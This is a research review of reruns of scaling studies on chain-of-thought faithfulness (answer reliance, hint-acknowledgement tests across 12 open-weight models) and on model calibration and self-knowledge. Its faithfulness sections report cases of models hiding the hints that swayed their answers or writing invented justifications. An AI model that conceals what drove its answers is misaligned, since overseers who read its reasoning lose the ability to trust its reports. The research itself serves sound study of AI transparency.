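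The rerun used adapted versions of all four 2023 tests. The adding-mistakes test replaced one word in the reasoning with its opposite. Among knowledge questions that a model had answered in both languages, the mistake changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. On mathematics and logic questions, the counts were 73 and 40. The explanation predicts this larger imbalance on knowledge questions, because a model has to work out a mathematical answer in any language but can recall a fact only if it has learned it.

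The evidence is mixed. The early-answering test did not show the pattern on knowledge questions, and within a single language, less confident answers did not depend more on the reasoning. Usable responses fell from 97% in English to 35% in Yoruba, so the remaining questions may differ between the two languages. Resck and colleagues found that their paraphrases changed the answer twice as often as their deliberate mistakes, which makes their version of that test very different from Anthropic's.

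### Early answering in reasoning models

Recent models often write much longer chains of thought because developers train them with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied early answering to two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). On MMLU questions, both models could often give their final answer almost as soon as they started reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, early answers started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

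To study the effect of model size, they added four Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict the final answer from part of the reasoning. On MMLU, the probe was more accurate at the start of the reasoning in larger models. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning, while for DeepSeek-R1 it was high early on.

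This agrees with the 2023 claim that larger models more often settle on an easy answer before they have written out the reasoning. The support is partial because the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gave similar results, and the 671-billion-parameter model is from a different series. Finding information about the answer with a probe also does not prove that the later reasoning has no effect. Boppana and colleagues left GPQA-Diamond out of the size comparison because the smaller models defaulted to particular answer letters, as Pythia did.

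### Reliance and human judgements of faithfulness

All these tests treat dependence on the reasoning as a sign of faithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared a related score with the human labels in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), which mark chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. The score measures how much the probability of the final answer changes when reasoning steps are removed one at a time. Larger changes are supposed to mean more faithful reasoning.

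Comparing the score with the labels gave the opposite result. The score identified unfaithful reasoning with an accuracy of 0.349, significantly worse than chance, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave 0.696, because 69% of the unfaithful chains led to wrong answers. Among correct answers, the average change was 0.23 for chains labelled faithful and 0.41 for those labelled unfaithful.

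Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can still work out the answer when one step is missing. A made-up justification for a given answer may not allow this. If so, low dependence can be a sign of competence, and a same-answer rate that rises with size need not mean that larger models explain themselves less honestly. The comparison covers two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Its labels come from people who could not observe the models' internal processes, so it tests agreement with human judgement rather than with the true cause of an answer.

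### Extending the test past 13 billion parameters

Xin's largest model has 14 billion parameters, so the study barely reaches the range in which Anthropic found its decline. The step-editing test could be rerun on much larger models with Qwen2.5, which comes in seven sizes up to 72 billion parameters. Such a rerun could refute Xin's account, which implies that reliance should fall with size on two-swap problems, which large models can increasingly solve without a chain of thought, and stay high on longer ones.

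A replicator who also wants the original score should change the order of the options between the runs with and without reasoning, and group the questions by whether the model was right in each run. Suppose two models each give the same answer in both runs on 70% of questions. One is right both times on 65% of questions and repeats a wrong answer on 5%, while the other is right both times on 40% and repeats a wrong answer on 30%. The first model's 70% mostly reflects knowledge. The second model often kept a wrong answer after reasoning about it, and editing its reasoning on those questions would show whether it had used that reasoning at all.

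## Testing faithfulness by whether models admit using a hint

Another common test of faithfulness puts a hint in the prompt and checks whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. In a 2026 study of 12 open-weight reasoning models, the acknowledgement rate had no clear relation to the number of parameters used per token. Studies that define faithfulness in other ways often find that larger models in a family do better. None of these studies directly tests the 2023 claim that models rely less on their written reasoning as they grow beyond 13 billion parameters.

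### How the test works

The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question without a hint, then asks it again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should include the hint as a reason for the answer.

acknowledgement rate = moved answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all moved answers

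Suppose a hint changes 60 of 200 answers, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 33 of those cases. The acknowledgment rate is 33 / 60, or 55%. The other 140 questions don't count because the hint didn't change their answers. With 60 cases, the margin of error is about ±13 percentage points, so comparing model sizes takes far more than 200 questions.

The acknowledgment rate also doesn't show how often hints change answers. If a larger model changes its answer on only 20 of the same 200 questions and acknowledges the hint in 11, its rate is also 55%, but the number of answers influenced by a hint it didn't disclose falls from 27 to 9. A replicator should report both the rate and this count.

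As in the sycophancy tests, some answers change at random. With four options, about a third of those changes would be to the hinted option, and the reasoning would be faithful without mentioning the hint. Asking each question twice without a hint shows how often answers change at random.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to reasoning models with six types of hint, and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

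### Why it can disagree with the same-answer rate

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) separates two meanings of faithfulness. Causal faithfulness means the answer depends on the written reasoning, and explanatory faithfulness means the reasoning reflects how the model reached its decision. The same-answer rate tests causal faithfulness, and hint acknowledgement tests explanatory faithfulness.

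A model can pass the hint test and fail the same-answer test, or the reverse. Suppose a hint leads a model to choose B, and the model writes an invented chemical argument for B that conceals the hint. If it would have chosen C without writing the argument, its answer depends on its reasoning, so it passes the same-answer test but fails the hint test. Another model might write that the professor says B, so the answer is B. That explanation is honest, but if the model would have answered B immediately, its unchanged answer counts as evidence of low faithfulness on the same-answer test.

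In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. They used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a hint's effect on the answer passes through the reasoning. In Llama 3.3 70B, the reasoning had a causal effect on the answer even when it never mentioned the hint. So if a model rarely mentions hints, that doesn't show that its reasoning has no effect on its answers.

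### Twelve open-weight reasoning models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the hint test on 12 models from nine developers, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The test used 498 questions, 300 from MMLU and all 198 from GPQA-Diamond. For each question, Young chose one wrong option at random and used it as the target of all six hints. The study included 5,976 runs without hints and 35,856 with them.

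One of the six hints only moved the target option to position A. It changed 186 answers, while the other five together changed 10,276. Young left the position hint out of the main analysis because it adds no text for a model to mention in its reasoning.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning used it to justify the answer. Mentioning the hint and then reasoning independently did not count. As a second measure, a pipeline searched for telltale phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three other language models then judged the remaining cases by majority vote.

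| Hint | What the prompt claims | Moved answers | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Acknowledged, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automated grading key expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
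| Unethical | Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed it | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Sonnet's judgement, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that had changed their answers. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints involving social pressure least often and those involving stolen answers or grading keys most often. Young suggests that safety training may encourage models to flag rule-breaking.

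The overall rate at which a model admits using hints depends partly on which hints change its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rate falls from 89.9% to 74.6% when each of the five hints has equal weight. Larger models may respond to a different mix of hints, so comparisons across model sizes should weight the hints equally or use one hint at a time.

### The relation with size

Young plotted the Sonnet rates against the logarithm of each model's active parameter count, which is the number of parameters it uses for each token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, whose active parameter count can be far below their total. A straight line explained only 7% of the variation between models (R² = 0.07).

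| Model | Active parameters | Moved answers | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Acknowledged, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.1B | 769 | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7B | 580 | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32B | 997 | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 982 | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 1,308 | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37B | 1,193 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 37B | 899 | 89.9% | 97.6% |

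QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think have the same number of parameters, but their Sonnet rates differ by almost 25 points. Young concludes that training method and model family matter more than size.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. ByteDance has not disclosed the size of Seed-1.6-Flash, and a fit to the other 11 models' published rates also gives an R² of 0.07, with a slight upward slope. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.4 to 0.75, so a fairly strong increase with size is still possible.

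The finding of "no relation with size" holds only for active parameters. Using total parameters instead for the same 11 models raises R² to about 0.55, and to about 0.49 with the pipeline's rates. This doesn't show that total size causes faithfulness, because the five models with more than 100 billion parameters are also the most accurate of the 11 without hints, and they come from four developers with different training methods.

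A flat trend across families can also hide an increase within each one. Suppose one developer's models score 60% at 8 billion parameters and 80% at 32 billion, while another developer's models score 40% at 32 billion and 60% at 128 billion. Each family gains 20 points when size quadruples, but a line fitted to all four points against the logarithm of size is exactly flat.

The Sonnet rate for the OLMo models rises by 24 points from 7 to 32 billion parameters, but this may not be due to size, because the smaller model is version 3 and the larger is version 3.1. Version changes seem to matter in other families. DeepSeek's newer model scores 15 points higher than R1 with the same number of active parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scores 12 points higher than the older QwQ-32B despite being smaller. A clean test of the effect of size would need more than two sizes, all from one version.

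### How much depends on the judge

The pipeline also reverses the OLMo result, giving the 7B model the higher rate. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), examines such disagreements on the same 10,276 cases. The overall rate was 69.7% with Sonnet, 82.6% with the pipeline and 74.4% with the phrase search alone. The phrase-search figures need checking, because the paper's rates by hint type imply an overall rate of about 82%.

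Sonnet and the pipeline disagreed most about sycophancy hints. In 883 cases, the pipeline counted the hint as acknowledged and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened only twice. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.06.

In a typical disputed case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the problem, and says it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts the mention, but Sonnet treats the professor's opinion as incidental. Both readings are defensible. A mention would alert a person to the hint, even if the model then claimed, perhaps wrongly, to have reached the answer independently.

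The models' ranking also depends on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moves from ninth to third. Part of OLMo's shift may be due to how much text each judge received. The three-model panel received only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning, while Sonnet received up to 8,000, with the middle removed from longer texts. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's reasoning had a median length of 3,290 tokens, which is probably over 10,000 characters. An acknowledgement near the end could therefore be included in Sonnet's text but missing from the panel's.

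Young had no human labels to show which judge was more accurate. For a rerun on several model sizes, the safest approach is to use at least two judges, give each the model's full reasoning, and count a trend only if it appears with every judge.

The same problem affects comparisons between papers. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's, although both used a version of Claude Sonnet as the judge. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible change in the model and different judging criteria.

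The measured rate of admitting a hint also depends on which text the judge reads. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces and about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the instructions required the final answer to be a single letter. A model that followed them could not mention a hint there, so the gap is weak evidence of concealment.

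### Other measures of faithfulness

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into the question instead of a hint. They checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the word, both when it had changed the answer and when it had not.

The second check matters because a model that repeats its whole prompt would mention every influential word and score 100% on a simple acknowledgement rate. In the earlier example, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 33 of the 60 cases where it moved the answer. If the reasoning also mentioned the hint in 77 of the 140 cases where it didn't move the answer, the rate would be 55% in both groups, and readers couldn't tell from a mention whether the hint had mattered. Young's acknowledgement rates cover only the moved answers, so they don't rule this out.

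Siegel and colleagues combined the two rates into one score, where 0.5 means mentions carry no information and 1 is perfect. Within each family of instruction-tuned models, larger models scored higher. The researchers caution that the tests used ordinary language and common-sense questions, where a model has little reason to hide what influenced it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour in similar cases. For example, a model might predict whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other models then predict its answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is

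gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen3 32B, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, which is 35.6% of the possible improvement. The scores in the two open families were:

| Family | Scores from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B) | 11.0%, 15.8%, 24.2%, 29.2%, 33.9%, 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B, 27B) | 17.5%, 36.5%, 33.7%, 34.9% |

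Qwen3's score rose steadily across six sizes, which is unlikely to be chance. Gemma 3's score roughly doubled between 1 and 4 billion parameters and then stayed between 33.7% and 36.5%. The closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues conclude that size matters only up to a modest level of capability. Part of the early rise could also come from larger models answering more consistently, since observers cannot predict a model that answers erratically, however good its explanations are.

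Mayne and colleagues also criticize hint tests because stronger models are becoming harder to mislead, so hints change fewer answers that researchers can study. This was not yet a serious problem for Young, whose hints changed at least 554 answers in every model.

Under a third definition, a model edits a text so that its own answer should change, and this counterfactual self-explanation is faithful if the answer does change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that each doubling of model size roughly doubled the odds of a faithful explanation. At that rate, a model that succeeds 20% of the time would succeed 33% of the time at twice the size. The largest model also succeeded more often than the smallest in every combination of dataset and model family. These figures are based on averages for each test setting, not individual answers, so they show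 a trend but don't isolate its cause.

Studies disagree on whether larger models are more faithful. Mayne and colleagues cite one earlier study with mixed results on size and another that found larger models less faithful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the 2023 and 2024 same-answer results with two studies that found larger models generally more faithful, and attributes such conflicts to differences in methods and models.

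### What this means for the 2023 claim

The decline that Lanham and colleagues reported in 2023 was in how much answers depended on written reasoning. As models improve, they could depend less on that reasoning while describing the influences on their answers more accurately. Whether large models admit using a hint more or less often would therefore neither confirm nor refute the 2023 result.

The newer evidence does count against the broader reading that larger models generally give less faithful explanations. If that were so, the other measures should also decline above 13 billion parameters. Mayne and colleagues' scores changed little in that range, rising by 1.7 points between Qwen3's two largest models and by 1.2 between Gemma 3's, with overlapping confidence intervals in both families.

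A replicator could use the same questions to test whether the six dense Qwen3 models admit using hints and whether they need written reasoning to reach their answers. Whenever a hint changes a model's answer, the replicator would record whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint, then ask the hinted question again without allowing any reasoning. If larger models gave the same answer more often without reasoning, and acknowledged hints at least as often as smaller ones, the 2023 decline would reflect less need for written reasoning rather than less honest explanations. But Qwen3's smaller assistants learned partly from larger ones, so finding no difference between sizes would be weak evidence that size has no effect.

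## Rerunning the calibration and self-knowledge results

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported that Anthropic's larger models gave more accurate probabilities and were better at judging their own answers. In most reruns on open base models, calibration on multiple-choice questions also improves with size, although Pythia's improvement occurs at accuracies close to guessing. There is less evidence on self-judgement, which in open models improves up to about 7 billion parameters and then levels off. The full P(IK) experiment trains a model to predict whether it knows an answer, and nobody appears to have repeated it across the sizes of an open suite.

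### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

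Here is an invented model that answers 100 questions:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 35% | 40% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| Middle | 30 | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| High | 50 | 90% | 78% | 12 points | 6.0 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 10 points. Most of that comes from overconfidence in the high bin.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how answers are binned. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while Zhu and colleagues, who ran the main study of Pythia, used ten bins of equal width. If nearly all of a model's confidences lie between 30% and 40%, those answers fall into a single equal-width bin, where overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others. A replicator should therefore compute ECE both ways before comparing it with the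 2022 results.

Calibration also differs from ranking, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average of (p − c)², where p is the confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

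Two invented models, each right on half of its questions, show how far these measures can diverge:

| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsure | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 85% | 45 points | 1.0 | 0.36 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check. A 90% confidence cutoff would catch every mistake the second model makes, even though that model is badly calibrated. A claim that larger models "know what they know" could refer to calibration or to the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and many reruns measure only one of these.

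### The 2022 claims

Kadavath and colleagues made three claims that a rerun has to test separately:

- **Multiple choice.** Larger models are better calibrated when they choose among lettered options, and the largest are well calibrated.
- **P(True).** A model can estimate the probability that an answer it has proposed is correct, and larger models do this better.
- **P(IK).** With training, a model can predict whether it will answer a question correctly before it answers. This ability partly carries over to new kinds of question, but its calibration often does not.

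For the multiple-choice claim, Kadavath and colleagues tested base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on BIG-bench, MMLU, TruthfulQA and two reading and logic tests. Calibration almost always improved with size, and it also improved when the prompt included five worked examples. It was worse in BIG-bench's default format, where the model writes out the chosen option instead of its letter. They expected letters to be easier because each is a single token, while a written-out option can take several.

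When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration worsened, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. But the models were well calibrated when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, except that the largest was overconfident at the extremes.

### The Pythia study

Zhu and colleagues tested all eight Pythia sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the first, the model predicted a randomly chosen token in text from the Pile. In the second, it predicted the first token of a name in text from Wikipedia, which tests factual recall. The third was MMLU with five worked examples.

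| Task | Accuracy as size grows | ECE as size grows |
|---|---|---|
| Next token in ordinary text | Rises | Below 10 points at every size, with little change |
| First token of a name | Rises | Falls more clearly |
| MMLU | Stays close to guessing | Falls at every step |

MMLU matches the original format most closely because the model chooses among lettered options. If size had no effect, the probability of error falling at every step across eight sizes would be 1 in 40,320, so chance is a poor explanation. This supports the direction of the 2022 claim, that error falls as models get larger.

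A fall in ECE can come from lower confidence alone, so it does not show that the larger Pythia models knew which questions they could answer. If a model is right about 25% of the time at every level of confidence, its ECE is roughly the gap between its average confidence and 25%. Such a model would have an ECE of 30 points if its average confidence were 55%, and 10 points if it were 35%, even though it could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones in either case. Zhu and colleagues did find that confidence fell as the models grew, and they suggest that the larger models may be more aware of their own limits.

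A weaker preference for particular letters in larger models could produce the same pattern. A small model that puts 90% of its probability on A whatever the question would have an ECE of about 65 points on MMLU. Bentham and colleagues found strong letter preferences in small preference-tuned Pythia models, so the untuned ones may have them too. Zhu and colleagues did not report AUROC, which would help decide between the two explanations. AUROC should rise above 0.5 if larger models are better at distinguishing questions they can answer from those they can't, but it could stay at 0.5 while ECE falls if they only have weaker letter preferences.

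Zhu and colleagues also followed the 1.4-billion-parameter model through training. On ordinary text, expected calibration error (ECE) settled at a low level early while accuracy kept improving, so a model doesn't need to be good at a task to be well calibrated on it. On MMLU, accuracy barely changed, while ECE fell until the final checkpoint, where it rose. They suggest that overfitting may explain the rise, but a single rise in one training run could also be noise.

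Calibration improved steadily with size in three other families (Llama 2, FLAN-T5 and Meta's older OPT), but the original LLaMA models had outliers. The direction of the trend therefore reproduced fairly widely, but not in every family.

### Where size seems to matter less

The weak trend on ordinary text is not surprising, since base models are trained to predict the next token. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) measures how much a correction to a model's next-token probabilities would reduce its loss. For ten Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the reduction was always below 0.05%. It was largest at 12 billion, the opposite of what the 2022 trend would suggest. These reductions are only a lower bound on the calibration error, because a better correction might lower the loss further, but they provide no evidence that larger Pythia models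 are better calibrated on ordinary text.

A newer result on open-ended questions is stronger evidence against a general effect of size on calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups a model's sampled answers by meaning, so that different wordings of one answer count together. If 60 of 100 samples mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 60%. Nearly all the base models in the study, even those with 1 billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly, and size made no significant difference.

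This may be compatible with the 2022 results. When a small model can't answer an open-ended question correctly, its samples can spread over many guesses, which keeps its confidence low. On a lettered question, it also has to match each option to a letter, and a preference for A can distort its confidence. If so, part of the improvement with size comes from being better at using the multiple-choice format. A replicator could test this by giving one suite the same questions in open-ended and lettered form. If ECE fell with size only in the lettered version, the format would explain the trend.

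Written reasoning can worsen calibration even in a base model. On school mathematics problems, the base models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* were calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident after a chain of thought. Their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. A rerun therefore has to keep the amount of reasoning the same at every model size.

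*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) uses "calibration" in a different sense, comparing the uncertainty in text a model generates with how well the model predicts human text. In four open model families, including Pythia and Qwen2.5, the gap between the two changed with model size at different rates for encyclopedia articles, stories and code. The study doesn't test whether confidence matches accuracy, so it neither supports nor contradicts the 2022 claim.

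### What post-training does to calibration

Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested RLHF models and found them badly miscalibrated. They suggested that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the behaviour that earns the most reward. Dividing the model's logits by a temperature T before converting them into probabilities largely fixed this. With two options, the effect is

new odds = old odds^(1/T)

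"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" recalibrated its RLHF model with a temperature of T = 2.5, which lowers a 95% confidence in one of two options to 76%. The same temperature worked on three different tests. Accuracy stays the same because the adjustment doesn't change which option is most likely. The paper cautions that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a single temperature couldn't correct.

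Zhu and colleagues studied post-training on LLaMA 7B, not on Pythia. They first fine-tuned the model on either Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model, or conversations written by OpenAssistant volunteers. Supervised fine-tuning generally worsened calibration. The decline was larger with Alpaca, and further passes through the data usually increased it. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, worsened calibration much less. Zhu and colleagues think Alpaca's repetitive examples caused the decline, but they describe this explanation as mostly intuition.

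Zhu and colleagues then applied PPO to the Alpaca-trained model and found no significant further loss of calibration. Anthropic's 2022 RLHF models had not gone through SFT, so RLHF could cause the loss of calibration that SFT had already caused in LLaMA. This difference could explain why the two results appear to contradict each other. Zhu and colleagues also used LoRA for the PPO stage and trained the reward model on GPT-4's rankings instead of human choices. Their result shows that this mild form of RLHF need not worsen the calibration of an already miscalibrated assistant, but it is weak evidence about RLHF applied to a well-calibrated base model.

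Later work supports the broader finding that assistants are less well calibrated than base models. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) calls the evidence for this consistent. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also found that post-training could break calibration, and that reinforcement learning tended to produce overconfidence. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), Llama 2's base model was well calibrated on single wordings of a question, while the RLHF assistant's answers varied more with the wording. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made answers much firmer, with only small gains in accuracy on most datasets, which also suggests worse calibration.

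*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports notably poor calibration after DPO as well, in versions of Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Mistral 7B. It selected those models partly because they were badly calibrated, so its results don't show how common poor calibration is among DPO models. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tries to improve the calibration of the same three models with further fine-tuning. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) instead uses a base model's confidence to correct that of assistants from the same family. It uses the 32-billion-parameter base model for Qwen2.5 assistants of every size, and the 70-billion-parameter one for Llama 3 assistants.

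Part of the damage may come from how researchers ask the questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested assistants only in their chat format. An assistant often begins a reply with a word such as "Certainly", so the probability of its first token may be a poor guide to its answer. A fair comparison would test the base model and the assistant with the same plain prompt, then test the assistant again in its chat format.

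A replicator could make this comparison with OLMo 2 after SFT and after DPO at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Fitting one temperature per checkpoint on a separate set of questions would also be useful. If larger assistants needed higher temperatures, post-training would be distorting their confidence more. If adjusting the temperature removed the calibration error at every size, the 2022 remedy would have reproduced.

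### Rerunning P(True)

P(True) takes two prompts. The model first answers a question at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. A second prompt then repeats the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The replicator reads the probabilities of the two letters and calculates

P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If A has a probability of 30% and B has 10%, P(True) is 75%. The remaining 60% goes to other tokens. A replicator should report that share, because a model that rarely produces either letter may not have understood the task.

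Kadavath and colleagues tested this on trivia, missing words in stories (LAMBADA), arithmetic, school math problems (GSM8K) and programming. They got better results when the prompt contained 20 worked examples and showed the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. Answers with P(True) above 50% were well above the model's overall accuracy, and the gap grew with model size. Without the worked examples, calibration was poor and most P(True) values were near 50%.

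Larger models are better at judging their own answers, which is more impressive than it looks because their mistakes are more plausible and their answers are harder to judge. When Kadavath and colleagues had models judge each other's answers, models of every size could classify answers from smaller models more easily.

The Brier score can hide a model's inability to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. A small model that gets 2% of programming problems right can give every answer a P(True) of 2% and score about 0.02, which is close to perfect. A larger model that gets half of them right would score 0.25 if it gave every answer 50%. Kadavath and colleagues noted this floor effect in programming, arithmetic and GSM8K. A rerun should therefore also report AUROC and set a minimum number of correct answers for including a model.

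Another problem with the original prompt is that "True" is always option A. A small model biased toward choosing A would appear to rate all its answers as true. Swapping the labels on half the questions would remove this bias from the average.

Open reruns give a mixed picture of size:

- *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) has a model check its own answers, a method close to P(True). Reliability improved between Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but did not rise steadily with size across all the models tested. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 behaved differently from others of similar size.
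- *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) covers open models from 3 to 120 billion parameters. Accuracy fell in smaller models, but Calibration-AUC stayed stable. Despite its name, that measure usually describes ranking.
- *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) reports a self-knowledge AUROC near chance at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.78 at 7 billion. It was 0.73 to 0.77 at 14 billion, 0.76 to 0.83 at 32 billion, and 0.81 at 72 billion.

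The last of these covers the widest range in small steps, and the jump from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters is too large to be noise. But each figure comes from only 200 questions. If half the answers were right, the margin of error at 0.78 would be about ±0.06, so a modest rise after 7 billion could have gone undetected. On another question set, the 72-billion-parameter model scored only 0.67. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.79 and 0.66 on the two sets, so the choice of questions mattered more than a tenfold difference in size.

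None of these three results shows that P(True) becomes better calibrated with size, since AUROC doesn't measure calibration. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reports ECE for P(True) on open models. On one question set, Qwen2.5 7B answered 21.4% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 40.5 points. Its Brier score was 0.397, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every answer a probability of 50%. Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode off, answered 31.3% correctly and had an ECE of 36.5 points. The two models are assistants from different generations, so the small improvement is weak evidence about the effect of size.

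According to the study, the main problem with comparing calibration across model sizes is that differences in accuracy distort the results. Suppose two models give every answer a confidence of 80%. If one is right 75% of the time and the other 40%, their expected calibration errors (ECEs) are 5 and 40 points, although neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Larger models are usually more accurate, so self-knowledge in an overconfident family can appear to improve with size only because the larger models get more questions right. Comparing sizes on questions of matched difficulty would reduce this problem.

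### How P(IK) works and what open weights allow

P(IK) is a prediction about a question, not about a particular answer. To build the training data, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers from the model for each trivia question at temperature 1. If 20 were right, the training set included that question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added a small output layer, called a value head, and trained it along with the rest of the model to predict these labels from the last token of the question.

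With 30 samples per question, the standard error of the success rate is about 9 percentage points for a question that the model gets right half the time. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses 20 samples, which raises the standard error to about 11 points. Either sample size is adequate for averages over thousands of questions, but not for judging a single question.

The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model after training on trivia alone, and after training on four tasks (trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and programming):

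| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic results show the difference between ranking and calibration. A model trained only on trivia ranked the problems almost as well as a directly trained model, but its Brier score was more than four times as high. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model gave low probabilities to everything and scored worse than a constant prediction of 50% would. AUROC on new tasks generally rose with model size, although only the largest model was tested on GSM8K.

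P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article containing the answer.

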